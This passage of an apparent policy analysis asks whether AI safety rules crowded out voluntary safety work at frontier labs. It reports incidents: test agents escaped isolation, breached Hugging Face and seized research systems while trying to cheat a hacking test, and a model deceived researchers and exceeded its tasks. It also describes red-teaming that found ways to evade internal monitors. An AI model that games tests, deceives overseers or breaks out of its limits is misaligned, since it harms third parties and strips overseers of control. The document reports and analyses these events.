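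xAI had argued that its honesty limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in such models, because they often act on a user's behalf. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the 50 percent limit. That might mean xAI worked to meet the limit and stopped there, as many Indian companies did at 2 percent, but a single result could easily be chance.

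None of these cases clearly shows a company doing less than before. xAI had no such limit until August 2025, so ignoring it left the company's practice roughly unchanged. OpenAI and Google may have done as much testing as for earlier models and still fallen short of their published promises. The companies may have failed to meet minimums they set for themselves, but crowding out would mean a drop in safety work beyond those minimums.

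### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, get online and search other companies' systems for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July and obtained some private data. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

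OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and the security team repaired the damage without understanding what had happened. OpenAI then restarted the tests. It traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, five days after Hugging Face had reported being attacked.

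The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had an answer that would have counted, but they kept going because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented this, but it used them mainly on customer products. When it later repeated the test with the standard ChatGPT settings, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that was mainly responsible, so a safety check just before release would not have caught the problem.

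OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both and listed what OpenAI had still not disclosed. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic found that Claude had done something comparable, and Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

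### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also introduced stronger isolation, moved staff to security and safety, and began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

OpenAI also monitored much more of its own research. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI says its monitoring had previously focused on staff use of its models and on its largest training runs. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most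 serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. It examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI announced the wider monitoring on 18 August. The review was published too late to have caused that expansion, but the reviewers may have told OpenAI about some of the gaps earlier.

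OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a small group of staff used it, it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

### Models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The slowdown on Astra did not last long. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI had been working on them for weeks, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough.

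OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October. On 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

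OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell, which is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than a new policy document. No American law required it to do so. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, it had promised to proceed only if the risks were acceptable, but it set the criteria itself. The cost was also limited, since OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 models by late November.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait until January to start the main training of its next model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause nine months earlier, so a company that drops a promise may still do what it had promised.

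The benefit may be small, however. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors had not committed to wait.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

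They also calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall gap suggests that most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything new. It is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Even so, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

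These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could raise its score with a promise it later ignores. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced the top-rated framework about two months after the study appeared. The new version would probably lose points for specifying fewer safeguards in advance but might gain some for its Risk Reports.

According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that their effectiveness was uncertain. Outside checks on whether companies follow the frameworks were still limited.

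### Testing whether the rules caused the steps down

If the rules crowded out safety work, effort on the practices they cover should have fallen at the covered companies after the rules began to apply. The next table groups the changes by how far the law requires each practice.

| Practice | Does law require it? | Changes since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI each added a second one |
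| Testing models and reporting the results | Yes | Anthropic added Risk Reports; critics disputed Google's Deep Think release |
| Conditional pauses | In part | Anthropic dropped its promise, then delayed training; OpenAI paused training and shelved a model |
| Protecting weights against state attackers | In part | Anthropic turned its promise into a recommendation |
| Limits on internal use | In part | OpenAI widened its monitoring and restricted its models |
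| Safety research | No | OpenAI said it moved staff to safety work |

Developers cut back most clearly on practices that the law requires only in part. In India, by contrast, generous companies cut back on the activity that the law had made ordinary. Anthropic dropped its unusual promise to pause, which still set it apart, and put more into testing and reports, which its competitors now also have to produce. If it had been cutting back on work because the law had made that work ordinary, it should have done the opposite.

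One smaller change fits crowding out better. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological risks from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months after including them in its separate compliance framework. A legal document with looser safeguards may have replaced a voluntary promise. GovAI suggests another explanation, that Anthropic no longer thought these risks were likely to cause a catastrophe.

If compliance work took up safety specialists' time, the pattern would be different, and the practices without a legal minimum should suffer most. Anthropic's changes to pauses and weight security look a little like this, but they changed what it promised for the future, and its existing security stayed in place. Diversion of staff would be easiest to find in safety research, but companies publish too little about staff and computing power for outsiders to check.

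Anthropic dropped its promise less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before the EU's duties applied or California had passed its law. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in earlier revisions, all made before SB 53 was in force and often without a clear explanation. This evidence shows that frameworks were already getting weaker, though the rules may still have contributed, because companies can respond to a law before it applies.

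Anthropic's stated reasons are also evidence that the law did not cause it to cut back. It complained that governments had done too little to make competitors take the same precautions, which suggests that a stricter law might have helped it keep its promise. This evidence is weak, though, because a company that had cut back because the law now seemed sufficient would be unlikely to say so.

### Comparing signatories with Meta and xAI

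Comparing signatories of the Code with other companies doesn't show whether compliance crowds out other safety work either, because the comparison includes only one large American developer that didn't sign the safety chapter. That developer is Meta; xAI did sign the chapter. All four companies that Gallagher criticises had signed it too. Meta's absence from that group isn't clear evidence against the Code, since Meta may have avoided criticism by making fewer promises that critics could check.

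Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it has also done some work that no law required. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it collaborated with METR, alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, on a study of whether AI agents could escape control inside the companies that build them. Because the AI Act applies to Meta too, comparing it with the signatories could at best show the effect of signing the Code, not the effect of the law.

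With so few companies, it is hard to separate a law's effect from chance. Suppose each of five developers has a 30 percent chance of weakening its framework in a given year, whatever the law says. The chance that at least one does so is 83 percent. If a law doubled each company's risk to 60 percent, that chance would rise to 99 percent. The fact that at least one company weakened its framework is therefore almost no evidence about whether the law made weakening more likely.

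### Whether the rules caused the steps up

The improvements are just as hard to attribute to the rules. Several came after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, which gave developers expecting scrutiny a new reason to be careful. But OpenAI had already restricted its research systems in July, right after discovering the intrusion. OpenAI says the accident and Astra's abilities forced it to act, and that explanation fits the order of events better than enforcement does.

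Other pressures were changing in the same months. Models were getting better at hacking, which made weak safeguards more dangerous for developers and everyone else. Competition gave each company a reason to release quickly, yet OpenAI shelved a model, perhaps because customers would not have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions.

Anthropic also had investors to consider. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) and announced its training delay 11 days later. A newly listed company may want to show investors that it takes the risk of an accident seriously, but it also has a reason to avoid delays that could reduce its revenue. The listing could therefore have made the delay either more or less likely, and nobody outside the company can tell which.
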